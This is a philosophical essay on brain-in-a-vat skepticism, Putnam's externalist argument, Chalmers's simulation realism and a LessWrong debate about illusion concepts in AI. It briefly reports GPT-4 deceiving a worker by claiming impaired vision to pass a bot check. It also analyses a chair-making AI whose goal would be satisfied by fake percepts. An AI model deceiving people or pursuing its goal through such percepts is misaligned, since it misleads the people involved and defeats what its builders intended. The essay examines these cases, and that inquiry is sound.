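The argument looks finished, but line 9 is about a sentence, and a BIV could reach it too. It would even be correct, because in vat-English "I am not a BIV" is true if the speaker is not a brain\* in a vat\*, and no BIV is one. So line 9 is compatible with my being a BIV. To get from the sentence to my situation, I need another premise:

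10. "I am not a BIV" is true if and only if I am not a BIV.

Lines 9 and 10 imply that I am not a BIV. Philosophers call a premise like line 10 *disquotation*, because it states when a sentence is true by removing the quotation marks and using the sentence. Such premises are normally trivial. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

Brueckner thinks this step isn't trivial here. If I don't yet know whether I am a BIV, I don't know whether I speak English or vat-English, so I can't tell whether the truth condition I want is the one in line 10 or the one with asterisks. He compares me to someone who knows that the sentence "Omega is not a regular cardinal" is true but doesn't understand it. She can remove the quotation marks and announce that Omega is not a regular cardinal, but she doesn't know what she has announced. Likewise, I have learned only that a certain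 sentence is true.

Christensen replied in 1993 that disquotation is correct in both English and vat-English, provided that one stays within the language. I do not have to know which of them I speak, only that I am speaking the language I am speaking. Wright makes the same point with a name from a novel. People in London know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" refers to the Scarlet Pimpernel, and they can say so and mean it, although they have no idea who he is. Similarly, I can know that my word "snow" refers to snow without being able to distinguish snow from every substance that might have taken its place.

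I find it hard to see what more Brueckner could demand, since someone who doubts the meanings of all her words can't state the doubt either. Ludwig agrees that the causal constraint alone gives us no reason to think we don't know what we mean, but he finds a problem in Putnam's argument for the constraint. In the spilled-paint example, two people would find exactly the same things by introspection, yet only one of them is thinking about trees. If minds work this way, nobody can find out by introspection what she is thinking, and Brueckner's worry returns. Otherwise, the example doesn't support the constraint. Ludwig does not conclude that the constraint is false, and he sets aside Putnam's other arguments for views of this kind.

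*Brains in Vats and Semantic Externalism* (Rinner 2016) discusses another difficulty, which Brueckner noticed in his later work. Any version of the argument that compares brains with brains\* assumes that the two are different, but we know only from experience that brains and trees are not features of a computer program. An argument meant to defend knowledge from experience against a skeptic should not rely on such knowledge.

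### The short version

Another reconstruction does without the asterisks:

1. If I am a BIV, I cannot consider whether I am one.
2. I can consider whether I am a BIV.
3. So I am not a BIV.

It doesn't matter here what, if anything, vat-English words refer to, as long as they don't refer to brains and vats. The premise that I can consider the question replaces the disquotation used in the earlier argument.

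A skeptic will object that I have no right to that premise until I know I am not a BIV. Thorpe and Wright answer with a dilemma. If she grants that I understand her story about the vat, she has given me the premise. If she doesn't, I have no reason to worry about a story I may not understand. They admit that this only silences an opponent. A proof should be able to give somebody who is undecided about the conclusion a reason to accept it.

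Their test case is a zoologist with malaria, who seems to see a jaguar on a sandbank and thinks "That cat is magnificent." On one theory, nobody can have such a thought unless there really is a cat for it to be about. She then wonders whether she is hallucinating. She can't reassure herself by reasoning that she has just had the thought, so there must be a cat, because once she doubts the cat, she has to doubt equally that she had a thought of that kind. An argument that starts from "I can think about water" and ends with "somebody in my community has come across water" looks suspicious for the same reason. It seems to let me find out something about the history of the world just by thinking.

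Thorpe and Wright argue that whether Putnam's argument has the same fault depends on what a BIV can think. If a BIV could have no definite thoughts at all, then when I wonder whether I am one, I am wondering whether I am thinking anything, and I am no better off than the zoologist. If a BIV merely has different thoughts from ours, I can go on assuming that I have the concepts I seem to have. They favour the second view of the skeptic's challenge and judge the charge of begging the question "not proven".

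Ebbs attacks the other premise, that a BIV cannot consider whether it is one. Suppose I set aside everything I have learned from experience and take seriously that I may be a BIV. I still accept disquotation, whatever language I turn out to speak. Then even if I suppose that I am a BIV, I should say that my word "brain" refers to brains, and so that I *can* consider whether I am a BIV, which is the opposite of Putnam's premise. To get his premise, I have to describe BIVs in a language that I take to be different from theirs, and I cannot assume that mine is different while I am setting aside what I know from experience.

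Ebbs's remedy is to stop setting our experience aside. Putnam wrote that his reasoning was neither purely empirical nor purely a priori, and Ebbs takes this literally. The vat story itself depends on the empirical discovery that the brain is the centre of the nervous system. Aristotle, for example, thought that the brain cools the blood. Putnam later complained that the skeptic steals her talk of computers, brains and electrical impulses from our picture of the world. So we may begin with that picture, including its account of how words get their meanings, and ask whether the vat story gives us a reason to abandon it. It does not, because our picture implies that anyone who can consider the story is not a lifelong brain in a vat.

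This also deals with Rinner's difficulty, since we may now use our knowledge that trees are not software. The argument can't help somebody who has already given up all her beliefs about the world. I think this limitation is acceptable, because she would also have given up her reasons for thinking that brains in vats are possible.

Most of this dispute is about whether a person can rule out being a BIV. The question of what a BIV could think depends only on the premise that Ebbs attacks, and his objection fails when we apply that premise to another brain. Wright imagines that he is a BIV in a vault in the British Museum. In that BIV's language, "brain in a vat" is meaningful, and the BIV can truly say that it refers to whatever he calls brains in a vat. But we can't conclude that it refers to what we call brains in a vat, because his language isn't ours. We can therefore hold that he is unable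 to think that he is a brain in a vat, even if we doubt that anyone can use this to prove that she isn't one.

### Brains that were not always in a vat, or not alone

The argument does not apply to someone whose brain scientists put in a vat last night, because her words "brain" and "vat" will keep their ordinary meanings for at least a while. If she wonders whether she is a brain in a vat, she is wondering about what has actually happened to her.

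Over time she may lose this ability. Wright supposes, for the sake of argument, that if someone secretly moved him to a duplicate of the Earth, his word "Edinburgh" would come to refer to the duplicate city after about ten years. The kidnapped woman's word "tree" might likewise come to refer to something in the computer, without her noticing. Her sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" could then become true while she was still in the vat. Wright points out that she could still think the old thought indirectly, as whatever she would have meant by that sentence when she was first old enough to understand it. A lifelong BIV cannot do this, because its words have meant the same all its life.

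Philosophers disagree about how much the recent case helps the skeptic. Christensen thinks it is as serious a problem as Putnam's case. Thorpe and Wright think we can usually dismiss it, because it leaves most of our knowledge of the past intact, including our knowledge that as of last week nobody could keep a brain alive in a vat. They also describe a harder case, in which the victim was kidnapped a few years ago and has formed all her beliefs about what surgeons can do since then. The kidnapping is too recent for her words to have changed their meanings, so she could certainly think that she is a brain in a vat, but Thorpe and Wright don't say whether she could rule it out.

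Putnam's argument also does not cover one lifelong case. Suppose a scientist raises a brain in a vat from the start and all its scenery is fake, but it learns language from him over a loudspeaker in its simulated nursery. If it can borrow the reference of his words, as the Internet Encyclopedia suggests, then its word "vat" refers to vats, and it can wonder whether it is in one even though its perceptions of its surroundings have always misled it. Putnam's conclusion therefore applies to agents that are cut off both from the relevant things and from everybody who can refer to them, and a lifetime of deception is not enough to cut an agent off in both ways.

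### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel thinks that Putnam's argument leaves the skeptic with a worse doubt. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he accepts for the sake of argument that a BIV can't have the true thought that it is a BIV. He concludes only that he must express his own doubt differently: "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth about what I am". He may lack the concepts he would need, and his circumstances may prevent him from getting them.

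Wright explains why Putnam's method does not reach this doubt. At best, it lets me refute every specific description of such a predicament that I can understand. Write $U(d)$ for "I can understand description $d$" and $A(d)$ for "$d$ describes a predicament of this kind that I am actually in". Then the method supports

$$\forall d\,\bigl(U(d) \to \neg A(d)\bigr), \qquad\text{which does not entail}\qquad \neg\exists d\,A(d).$$

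We can correctly think of lifelong brains in a vat that they are brains in a vat. Wright worries that there could be a similar thought about us that only somebody else could have. If we are in such a predicament, we should expect not to understand the true description of it.

Nagel's thought still requires concepts, and the causal constraint might prevent a BIV from having those too. Putnam tried to show in 1994 that it does. According to Thorpe and Wright, he pressed his opponents to explain how our situation might resemble a BIV's, and argued that natural ways of explaining this use notions such as cause, space and fundamental law, which a BIV would not have.

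Putnam may be right about "space", since whatever a BIV calls space could be a pattern in the program. I am less sure about "cause". The machinery causes the BIV's experiences, and the BIV's decisions cause changes in the machinery, so it is always involved in real causation. Putnam could answer that its word "cause" refers to something else, perhaps the regular way in which fire in the image follows matches in the image. The causal constraint alone does not settle this, because it applies to things like trees, and causation is not that sort of thing.

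Thorpe and Wright suggest a version that avoids the problem. It is roughly the thought that some facts would matter enormously to me if I knew them, but I can't represent them because I can't refer to the things they involve. This thought requires logical concepts such as "some" and "not", and the concepts of a thinker, reference and mattering. Nobody has causal contact with "not", so a constraint strict enough to deprive a BIV of it would deprive us of it too. If Putnam is right to assume that a BIV has thoughts, then it is a thinker, and if any of his three candidates for what its words refer to is correct, then some of its words refer to things. I can't find any concept on the list that a BIV would lack under a reasonable reading of the causal constraint.

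The Stanford Encyclopedia sketches an argument by Ebbs that the doubt is nonetheless empty. When we learn Danish or Chinese, we may gain concepts we lacked, but the speakers live in the same space and time as we do and deal with many of the same things. Learning these languages therefore gives us no reason to think that some further thought would undermine all our present ones. For a thought to be as foreign to us as ours are to a brain in a vat, somebody would have to apply words to "objects" that we cannot describe in terms of anything we can locate in space and time, and a content externalist can make no sense of that.

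This seems to me to ask too much. It may well show that we have no reason to believe we are in such a predicament, and that we can't fill in the details. But a general thought can be meaningful even if nobody could give an instance of it. We understand the claim that there are facts nobody will ever think of, though nobody could give an example without thinking of it. We can also check Nagel's thought from outside by attributing it to a BIV. If the BIV thinks that it can't refer to some things that are very important to its situation, we can see that it is right, because we can refer to those things, namely brains and vats. So this thought could be true even though the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" could never be true when the BIV used it.

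A thought this abstract may be weak as a skeptical argument. Thorpe and Wright make this complaint about a similar scenario, in which all my experiences fit my beliefs but the beliefs are false. They compare it to a junior detective's suggestion that perhaps the obvious suspect didn't do it, made without naming anyone else who could have. The suggestion doesn't explain the evidence, so it gives the senior detective no reason to change her mind. But she still understands it, and she only needs to understand a possibility to represent it.

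In this way, the BIV can represent mainly its own ignorance. It can correctly think that something very important lies beyond its concepts. But to be right in thinking that its percepts *mislead* it, it must also have got something wrong. If its word "tree" refers to features of the program, many of its everyday beliefs about what it calls trees may be true, as we would expect on Davidson's view of belief.

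## Whether a lifelong simulation would be an illusion at all

Suppose a woman has spent her whole life in a computer simulation so thorough that she has never noticed a flaw, and she puts her cup down on what she takes to be a table. Most people would say that there is no table, and that she is in a global illusion if anyone is. David Chalmers thinks that there is a table, that she sees it, and that she is right about most other everyday matters too. If this view, simulation realism, is correct, the usual example of a global illusion isn't one, and she could find out that she lives in a simulation without finding out that her senses had misled her.

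The case that a lifelong simulation would not be an illusion began with Chalmers's *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), which applies the standard skeptical argument to such a simulation, or "matrix". Chalmers grants that he can't rule out being in a matrix, but denies that he would then probably be wrong to think he is in Tucson. He takes the matrix hypothesis to be a claim about what the world is made of and where it came from. If it is true, physical processes are computational at bottom, minds are separate from those processes but interact with them, and beings outside physical space and time created physical reality. None of this implies that there are no tables. Many people believe that a god made the world without concluding that tables don't exist. Likewise, a physicist who became convinced that particles consist of bits would think she had learned what tables are made of.

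Davidson's and Putnam's work had already suggested that a lifelong brain in a vat could be right about what it calls trees. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018), agrees with the conclusion but thinks a causal link between a word and something in the computer is not enough to establish it. Chemists once explained burning by a substance they called phlogiston. A real process caused them to use the word, but the word referred to nothing, because that process did not meet the conditions for being phlogiston. The woman's word "table" might refer to nothing for the same reason. To rule this out, Chalmers has to show that something in the computer meets the conditions for being a table.

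### What the table would be

He does this with *structuralism*, the view that every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a claim about structure. A structural claim tells us which things and properties there are, how they affect one another and how they affect our experience. Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed a method for finding the equivalent. Suppose a theory says various things about electric charge, and write the theory as $T(\text{charge})$. Now take out the word "charge" and say only that some property behaves in all those ways:

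$$\exists\varphi\,T(\varphi).$$

Structuralists hold that the new sentence means the same as the old one, because "charge" always just meant the property that behaves as the theory describes. Only a core of the theory can matter to that meaning, since we would not deny that charge exists if some minor part of the theory turned out to be wrong.

Everyday beliefs can go through the same procedure. Take "there is a table here", and suppose that the table has a mass of 20 kilograms and stands 2 metres away. Part of what the belief says is then

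$$\exists x\,\exists\varphi\,\exists\psi\,\bigl(R_1(\varphi)\wedge R_2(\psi)\wedge \varphi(x)=20\wedge \psi(x,\text{me})=2\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the table, $\varphi$ gives each object a number for its mass, and $\psi$ gives each pair of objects a number for the distance between them. $R_1$ is the condition that $\varphi$ plays the role of mass. Objects with more mass are harder to accelerate, gravity acts on mass, and mass normally causes experiences of heaviness. $R_2$ is the condition that $\psi$ plays the role of distance. Distances between things usually change gradually, things affect each other more strongly when they are close, and a thing 2 metres away normally looks about 2 metres away.

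Something in the simulation fits this description. The table is a data structure, its mass is a number stored in that structure, and the program can calculate its distance from the woman's simulated body. When she pushes the table, the program uses the stored mass to work out how fast it should move, changes its stored position and sends her the matching sights and sensations. When she puts her cup on it, the table's data stop the cup's stored position from moving lower. So there is an object with a mass of 20 kilograms, 2 metres away, that holds up her cup. She may not know that it consists of data, but people saw tables for thousands of years without knowing what wood consists of.

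The general argument has two premises:

1. Every physical claim is equivalent to a structural claim.
2. If a positive structural claim is true in an unsimulated world, it is also true in a perfect simulation of that world.

So any positive physical claim that is true in the unsimulated world is also true in the simulation. The word "positive" excludes claims such as "nothing exists beyond the physical universe", because a simulation involves extra things, including the computer. Chalmers applies the same idea to particles in his book *Reality+* (2022). His summary in *Précis of Reality+* is that photons are whatever plays the photon role, and digital entities play that role in a simulation, so photons there are digital entities.

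Structuralism can make beliefs true too easily. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that if a structural sentence contains only logical and mathematical words, almost any world with enough objects will satisfy it, since we can always pick out some miscellaneous set of properties with the required pattern. If our beliefs were structural in this way, we could be wrong about little more than how many things exist. Chalmers therefore requires that the properties be reasonably natural and that they stand in causal and lawlike relations to each other and to experience.

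Local illusions depend on this requirement too. Suppose "red" means whatever property normally causes reddish experiences. If that property could be one defined to cover everything that has ever caused such an experience, including a white wall at sunset, nothing would ever falsely look red. Chalmers answers that such a property is too miscellaneous to be redness, although he admits that he can't say exactly how natural a property has to be. On his account, a mirage in a simulation is still a mirage, because the data behind the shimmer on the road are not the kind that make up the simulated lakes.

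### Thinking that one is in a simulation

If Putnam is right, a lifelong brain in a vat cannot think that it is one. Chalmers thinks that a being in a simulation can think that it is in a simulation, because the two thoughts use different sorts of words. "Brain" and "water" pick out whatever plays a certain role in the speaker's surroundings, which is why Oscar and Toscar mean different things by "water". "Computer" applies to anything with a certain organisation, whatever it is made of, so speakers inside and outside a simulation can mean the same thing by it. He also finds it much harder to construct a Twin Earth case for "cause", "object", "person" or "three". If he is right, the woman can think "I am living in a computer simulation", and her thought will be true. His view also suggests that a lifelong brain in a vat could mean *cause* by "cause".

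But this thought is different from the thought that her perceptions mislead her. When physicists found that solid objects are mostly empty space, people went on calling them solid, because they had used "solid" to mean roughly that a thing resists being penetrated. Similarly, the woman can learn that her table consists of data and go on calling it a table. If she concludes instead that there is no table, she has replaced a true belief with a false one. She understands the sentence "everything I perceive is an illusion", but it isn't true of her.

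An engineer outside the computer will disagree with her about the table, and Chalmers can explain why both of them are right. The Empire State Building, he says, has a mass of 331 million kilograms, but circuits weighing a few grams might run a perfect simulation of it, and nothing in those circuits has that mass. "Mass" means whatever property plays the mass role *for the speaker*. When the engineer uses the word, it refers to a physical property that the simulated building lacks, but when somebody who has always lived in the simulation uses it, it refers to a computational property that the building has. We usually imagine the woman and her cup from the engineer's position, which may be part of why it seems so obvious that she is deceived.

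### Beliefs that would still be false

A simulation differs in several ways from the world it copies. Its properties are less fundamental, because they depend on what happens in the computer. Its laws are not guaranteed to hold, since the simulators might change the program or switch it off. When one simulated billiard ball hits another, a central processor carries the effect from the first ball to the second. So a simulated physicist would be mistaken if she believed that mass is fundamental or that the law of gravitation can have no exceptions.

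To test whether such mistakes affect ordinary beliefs, Chalmers asks whether we could make the corresponding discovery in an unsimulated world and still believe in tables. We could find out that mass depends on something deeper, that gravity works only in our part of the cosmos, or that a god connects every cause with its effect. None of these discoveries would lead us to say that tables have no mass. The test gives the same result for Descartes's demon and for a lifelong dream, provided that the demon or the dreamer keeps track of a whole world. The table would then depend on somebody's mind, so anyone who thought it existed independently of all minds would be wrong about that, but still right that it was in front of her.

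The test works less well for the way things *look*. A ripe tomato seems to be covered in a simple, glowing redness that belongs to the tomato itself, and the room seems to be a single fixed container for everything in it. Chalmers calls these qualities *Edenic*, after the Garden of Eden, where he suggests things really would have been as they look. Nothing in a simulation has these qualities, but he thinks nothing in our world does either, because colour experiences come from complicated physical properties that don't resemble Edenic redness, and because relativity makes lengths depend on a frame of reference. We still correctly say that tomatoes are red and that some people are six feet tall, so he concludes that ordinary beliefs don't require Edenic qualities.

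Chalmers's view comes closer to a global illusion than his conclusion might suggest. He accepts that perception constantly presents us with colours and a kind of space that do not exist. No perception ever corrects this, yet people can still think that they are misled in this way and give reasons for it. This falls short of the skeptic's global illusion only because, on Chalmers's account, our beliefs commit us to less than our experiences present.

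Terry Horgan argues that a lifelong simulation would be an illusion about space, an objection Chalmers reports and answers in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). Horgan agrees that our judgments about colour can be true without Edenic colours. But he thinks that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, that our judgments are about those properties, and that our world has them. On his view, a brain in a vat is acquainted with the same properties and is wrong whenever it judges that something has them. Chalmers replies that Edenic space is Euclidean, is the same for every observer and depends on nothing deeper, and that modern physics casts doubt on whether real space has any of these features. If Horgan is right that spatial judgments require Edenic space, he may have to say that physical theories about space are false even if they get the structure right and make successful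 predictions.

The reply has force, but Horgan can resist it. The space of relativity still has much in common with the space we seem to see, whereas two simulated objects that look close together may be stored in memory chips at opposite ends of a building. Horgan holds that only some properties can count as spatial. Chalmers fairly complains that this restriction is unclear, but his own requirement that properties be "reasonably natural" isn't much clearer. If Horgan is right, a lifelong simulation is a global illusion, and its victim should be able to say what is wrong, because she is acquainted with the same spatial properties as we are and so can think that nothing is located where it seems to be.

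Christopher Peacocke also attacks the account of space. He imagines a world with two spatial dimensions in which events are sounds. The sounds can move gradually up and down in pitch, and they affect each other only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then does much of what a third dimension of space would do, but it isn't one. Chalmers replies that if pitch had been producing our own experiences of a third dimension all along, we would say that we had discovered what that dimension consists of. This reply makes the definition of space depend partly on spatial experience, and Peacocke objects that this is circular if we can describe spatial experience only by mentioning space. Chalmers answers that the definition isn't circular, because the experience involves Edenic space, while the space he is defining is whatever causes the experience.

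Peacocke also argues that seeing a cube gives a person evidence that there is a cube, and that since simulations contain no cubes, she can know that she isn't in a simulation. This argument relies on rejecting simulation realism. Chalmers replies with a story in which a reliable authority tells me that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just taken a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. Even if I am seeing a real cat, I should be only 50 per cent confident that I am.

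Grace Helton objects that structure may not be enough for a mind, even if it is enough for a table. A simulation could contain only one conscious person, with everyone else merely behaving as if they were conscious, and simulators might prefer this to save resources or avoid causing suffering. Chalmers largely concedes the point, because he is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness. He doubts that most conscious beings would live in such simulations, since a million of them would contain only a million conscious people, while a single ordinary simulation could contain a billion. The only conscious person in a simulation would still be right about where her friends were standing, but Chalmers agrees that she would be wrong about something that matters enormously to her, because the friends who seem to love her would feel nothing.

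### Deceptive simulators and small worlds

The discussion so far has assumed that the simulation faithfully copies an ordinary world. In a 2024 symposium on *Reality+*, two critics accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that a perfect simulation deceives nobody, but objected that we might be in an imperfect one. A third contributor, Peter Godfrey-Smith, set that issue aside and argued that we shouldn't take the simulation hypothesis seriously. His *Simulation Scenarios* (2025) answers Chalmers's comments on that argument.

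Susan Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism*, describes a superintelligent AI called Pandora that builds a simulated universe to deceive its inhabitants. Pandora makes it as unlike her own world as possible, with invented laws of nature, a fake history and a made-up religion, and fills its internet with AI programs that spread disinformation. Schneider accepts that everything in this universe is real in the sense that it exists, but she holds that the universe is still an illusion because its designer set out to distort reality on a large scale. A climate scientist's simulation is not an illusion in Schneider's sense, because the scientist is trying to represent reality accurately.

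Chalmers answers that people can intend to deceive others and fail. The machines in *The Matrix* may have meant to give humans the illusion that there are tables, but if he is right about tables, they failed. Pandora's invented laws are the real laws of the world her inhabitants live in. The inhabitants don't know the laws of the world outside, but they can be ignorant of those laws without having false beliefs about them. An inhabitant who believed that Pandora's laws also held in base-level reality would be wrong, but Chalmers thinks few everyday beliefs are like this. He accepts that the disinformation would deceive people, as it does in our own world. He therefore accepts that a world could be partly illusory, but he is inclined to deny that it could be wholly so.

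The fake history is harder to classify. If Pandora simulated all of it, then it happened in the world that her inhabitants' beliefs are about. If she started the simulation last week with the fossils and archives already in place, it did not happen there, and this could make a great many beliefs false at once. Chalmers discusses people who come into existence with all their memories, and suggests that many of those memories would be true of whatever model the simulators had used to produce them. This seems less convincing than what he says about tables. The woman's table is there now and holds up her cup, but a model used once to write memories may never have contained anything that behaved like the remembered events.

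Schneider also offers reasons to take the possibility seriously. If civilisations elsewhere are millions or billions of years older than ours, she thinks, the ones best able to simulate a universe would probably be AIs, and AI systems can be deceptive. Her example is a test in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots and claimed to be a person with impaired vision. She thinks the chance of an illusory simulation may be below ten per cent, even for somebody who accepts the argument that we probably live in a simulation of some kind. Chalmers replies that an AI able to run a universe might have overcome such faults, though he admits that our world contains plenty of misinformation. Neither the estimate nor the reply bears on whether Pandora could make *everything* her inhabitants believe false.

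Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that if we live in a simulation, we should take seriously that it may be small or brief. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, the simulation contains a single city that has existed for at least a hundred years. Its people and buildings are real, and its residents have real conversations. But anyone who looks past the city's edge sees a false screen, and anyone who travels beyond the city disappears and later reappears with false memories of having been away. News from elsewhere is fake, as are the childhoods of people who didn't grow up in the city.

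Chalmers asks where the false memories come from. If he returns to New York with detailed memories of a trip to San Francisco, the obvious source of those details is a detailed model of the city and his trip there. If he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, something must have produced Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and Chalmers would soon have noticed if the model were crude. The simulated Schwitzgebel would also mention conversations with other people, some of whom would appear on video calls themselves. With millions of New Yorkers travelling, calling and reading the news, the simulators would end up simulating most of the Earth, and most of the New Yorkers' beliefs about the rest of the world would be true.

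This is a good objection to a simulation that simplifies carelessly, but it assumes that whatever produces convincing evidence of a city must have the structure of a city. Sometimes a much simpler process can produce the same evidence. Chalmers, in *Online Appendices for Reality+*, gives the example of a bowl of ice that melts over a day while nobody watches. The simulators only need the temperature of the water at the end, so they can skip the melting. A hurricane is riskier to simplify because it leaves traces that somebody may later examine. A program that can generate holiday photographs and plausible small talk might fall somewhere in between. Chalmers counts an AI system that convincingly imitates a person as a high-grade simulation of that person. But by structuralist standards, it has to share the person's causal organisation as well as produce the same words, and whether it would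 do so is an open question.

Chalmers allows for very small simulations, such as one of a person thinking about philosophy in a room for a few minutes, before she has time to go through her memories or contact anyone. He expects far more people to live in large simulations, because even if there were a million tiny simulations for every large one, the large one might hold billions of people. He still thinks that if we are in a simulation, the probability that it is a small one is at least one in ten.

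Even the smallest of these simulations leaves some beliefs true. The philosopher in her room is wrong about the street outside but right about her chair. In a simulation that reproduces only visible objects, people are right about chairs and wrong about electrons. Perhaps each of our beliefs about the world is false in some limited simulation. As with Descartes's dreams, it doesn't follow that there is a single simulation in which all of them are false.

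### What kind of global illusion is left

Chalmers suspects that the idea of a demon deceiving me about everything is incoherent. To give me an orderly stream of experience, the demon would have to keep track of a world, and my beliefs would be about that world. He says much the same about a case in which a demon produces my experiences one day, a dream the next and a simulation the day after, since a common model would probably keep them consistent. He thinks that anything that systematically explains the regularities in my experience will have enough of the right structure to make many of my physical beliefs true.

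The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution selects for useful perceptions, whether or not they are accurate, so the world is almost certainly not as it appears. Chalmers considers elsewhere how this argument would apply to numbers. Suppose that three balls always looked like two and two always looked like three. If somebody took a ball away from what looked like a pair, there would suddenly seem to be three. Mistakes about structure are hard to sustain because they tend to clash with later perceptions in this way, which makes them local illusions.

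A recording could avoid such clashes without containing a world. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they want. In one version that Chalmers describes, the operators scan a person's brain and run millions of simulations until they find one in which her life goes as she wants. They then connect her brain to a replay of that simulation. If her brain is deterministic, she will make the same choices as in the earlier run, and everything will seem to respond to her.

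Suppose such a machine plays back only the signals from the earlier run, and has supplied all the percepts of somebody's life. She reasons as well as anyone. When she leans on the table it feels firm, and she believes it would have moved if she had pushed it. But the recording would have continued unchanged whatever she had done. This matters for structuralism because Chalmers holds that a simulation must have the right counterfactual structure, which covers what would have happened as well as what does happen. He could reply that her beliefs are about the earlier run, in which there was a table that would have moved, much as we see a star by light that left it long ago. Even so, there is no table in front of her now, and she is wrong whenever she thinks there is. This looks like a better example of a global illusion than a perfect simulation does.

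Chalmers also considers a world that contains only conscious experiences. A single law makes them match, moment by moment, the experiences people would have in an ordinary world. He doubts that such a law is possible. If it is, he argues, it would have to work through states that mirror the ordinary world, and those states would amount to an external world.

Chalmers makes one exception to the claim that our beliefs would be mostly true, for cases in which our experience is coherent only by chance. Random stimulation might happen to produce a coherent stream of experience, or there might be no external world at all and experiences might follow one another in good order by coincidence. He concedes that ordinary physical beliefs would then be false, because nothing would have the structure they require. He rejects this hypothesis, without calling it incoherent, because it leaves the order in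 our experience unexplained when better explanations are available.

At least one global illusion is therefore coherent by Chalmers's own standards. To think of it, an agent needs the concepts of experience and cause, and some idea of the structure that its beliefs attribute to the world, but no special contact with brains or vats. The woman at the table can use these concepts to think that nothing with that structure causes any of her perceptions. She would be wrong in a perfect simulation but right if her experiences were an accident, although she would have no good reason to think so.

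## What an "is an illusion" predicate has to say

The designer of an artificial agent has to decide which concepts to build in and which to let it learn. In *Chantiel's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Chantiel asked what base-level reality is and whether it differs in kind from the abstractions we use in our models. The discussion that followed centered on whether an AI that draws no such distinction could still conceive of a lifelong illusion. An *illusion predicate* is a concept, or a variable in a model, that an agent uses to classify something as an illusion. Chantiel thought that an AI could learn one from mirages, but another commenter doubted that this would be enough.

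### Mirages and hats

Chantiel at first had the impression that subatomic particles actually exist while chairs are only abstractions. But suppose physicists keep discovering smaller particles forever, and each discovery improves their predictions. Chantiel found it more natural to say that such a world has no base level than to suppose that it has a hidden one. An AI could also do without the idea of a base level. It would have models of both particles and chairs, and would use whichever predicted well enough without too much computation. If the people around it talked about "base-level reality", it could learn when they use the phrase, just as it learns when they use "chair".

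The other commenter replied that an AI should be able to ask how correct its models are, and to tell the hypothetical from the actual and illusion from substance. This requires something close to the concept of base-level reality, even if the AI has no word for it. Without that, the commenter expected it to reason much worse than people do.

Chantiel answered with the example of an AI in a desert that keeps seeing what looks like an oasis but finds only sand whenever it gets closer. The AI will predict better if it learns to classify some of these sights as illusions, and nobody has to build that predicate in. It could also notice that some people hallucinate and act wrongly as a result, and then consider whether the same thing happens to it. Chantiel asked for one case in which an AI would make a wrong prediction or take a wrong action because it lacked a special notion of base-level reality,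 but the commenter didn't give one.

They did agree that an agent could have the concept of a mirage without having the concept of a lifelong illusion. The commenter thought such an agent's thinking would fall well short of human thought.

Chantiel then tried to show that an AI would be able to represent the possibility that its percepts mislead it about reality. Suppose that an AI lives in a simulation that popped into existence without a cause, and that the rest of the universe contains giant hats and no aliens. Suppose also that the best explanation of the AI's percepts is that aliens built the simulation. The AI could describe the universe as it really is. Since it also understands how evidence works, it could add that everything it has perceived makes this description look false. It would then seem to be representing the possibility that its percepts mislead it, and it would rightly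 give that possibility a very low probability.

The commenter objected that the AI can't do this without the distinction it is supposed to lack. Considering the hat world means building a model of reality, and to consider it only as a possibility, the AI must grasp that what is true in the model may not be true in reality. Chantiel replied that the AI would have a notion of reality but would count chairs and tables as part of it. Ordinary people often don't distinguish base-level reality from abstractions either, yet they can imagine a lifelong illusion. The discussion ended there, with each unsure what the other meant.

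Chantiel and the commenter seem to have been arguing about different distinctions. Chantiel denies that an AI has to treat particles as more real than chairs. This looks right, because the thought "all my perceptions mislead me" doesn't depend on whether chairs are as real as their atoms. It doesn't require a lowest level of reality either, since even if every world were a simulation inside another one, without end, an inhabitant could still be wrong about what surrounded her. The commenter is defending the distinction between a model and what it models, which the hat hypothesis does require.

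But the commenter infers too quickly that a system that uses this distinction has a concept of it. A chess program that examines a move and rejects it treats the move as merely possible, but has no concept of possibility. A program could also store a hundred hypotheses about the weather, with a probability for each, without any of them being about the program's own models. The hat hypothesis is different because it includes the claim that the AI's evidence is misleading. Without that claim, it would only be a hypothesis about a strange universe.

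### Three deserts

Three possible worlds illustrate what an agent needs in order to state that part. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, including everything the agent never perceives. In each world, a traveller sees what looks like water and walks towards it. World $O$ contains an oasis, and world $M$ contains only a mirage. In world $S$ there is no water, and a computer supplies all her percepts from birth to death. They are exactly the percepts she has in $O$, including the taste of the water.

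| World | First glimpse | On arrival | Is there water? | Do later percepts correct the glimpse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $O$ (oasis) | looks like water | tastes like water | yes | no |
| $M$ (mirage) | looks like water | dry sand | no | yes |
| $S$ (simulated desert) | looks like water | tastes like water | no | no |

Readers who accept Chalmers's simulation realism can instead suppose that the percepts in $S$ fit together by accident, since Chalmers grants that her beliefs about water would then be false.

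The simplest illusion predicate is about one appearance. Write $A_t\,p$ for "at time $t$ it appears to the agent that $p$". She has an illusion about $p$ at $t$ if

$$A_t\,p \wedge \neg p.$$

Appearing is not the same as believing here. A traveller who knows all about mirages still sees something that looks like water.

The difficulty is that "not $p$" has two readings. The traveller could mean only that later percepts will contradict the appearance, in which case her predicate applies to the glimpse in $M$ but not in $O$ or $S$. Or she could mean that there is no water, whatever she goes on to perceive, in which case it applies in both $M$ and $S$. Both readings classify every mirage and every real oasis the same way, so even a thousand examples of each would not teach Chantiel's AI one reading rather than the other.

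The commenter had no example of a wrong prediction because both readings lead to the same predictions about percepts. A wrong action is easier to find. Chantiel mentioned an AI whose goal is to make chairs. Suppose someone offers it a machine that will show it a lifetime of successful chair-making. If "there is a chair" means to this AI only that it has chair-like percepts that nothing later corrects, the machine fully satisfies its goal, even though the AI's builders wanted actual chairs.

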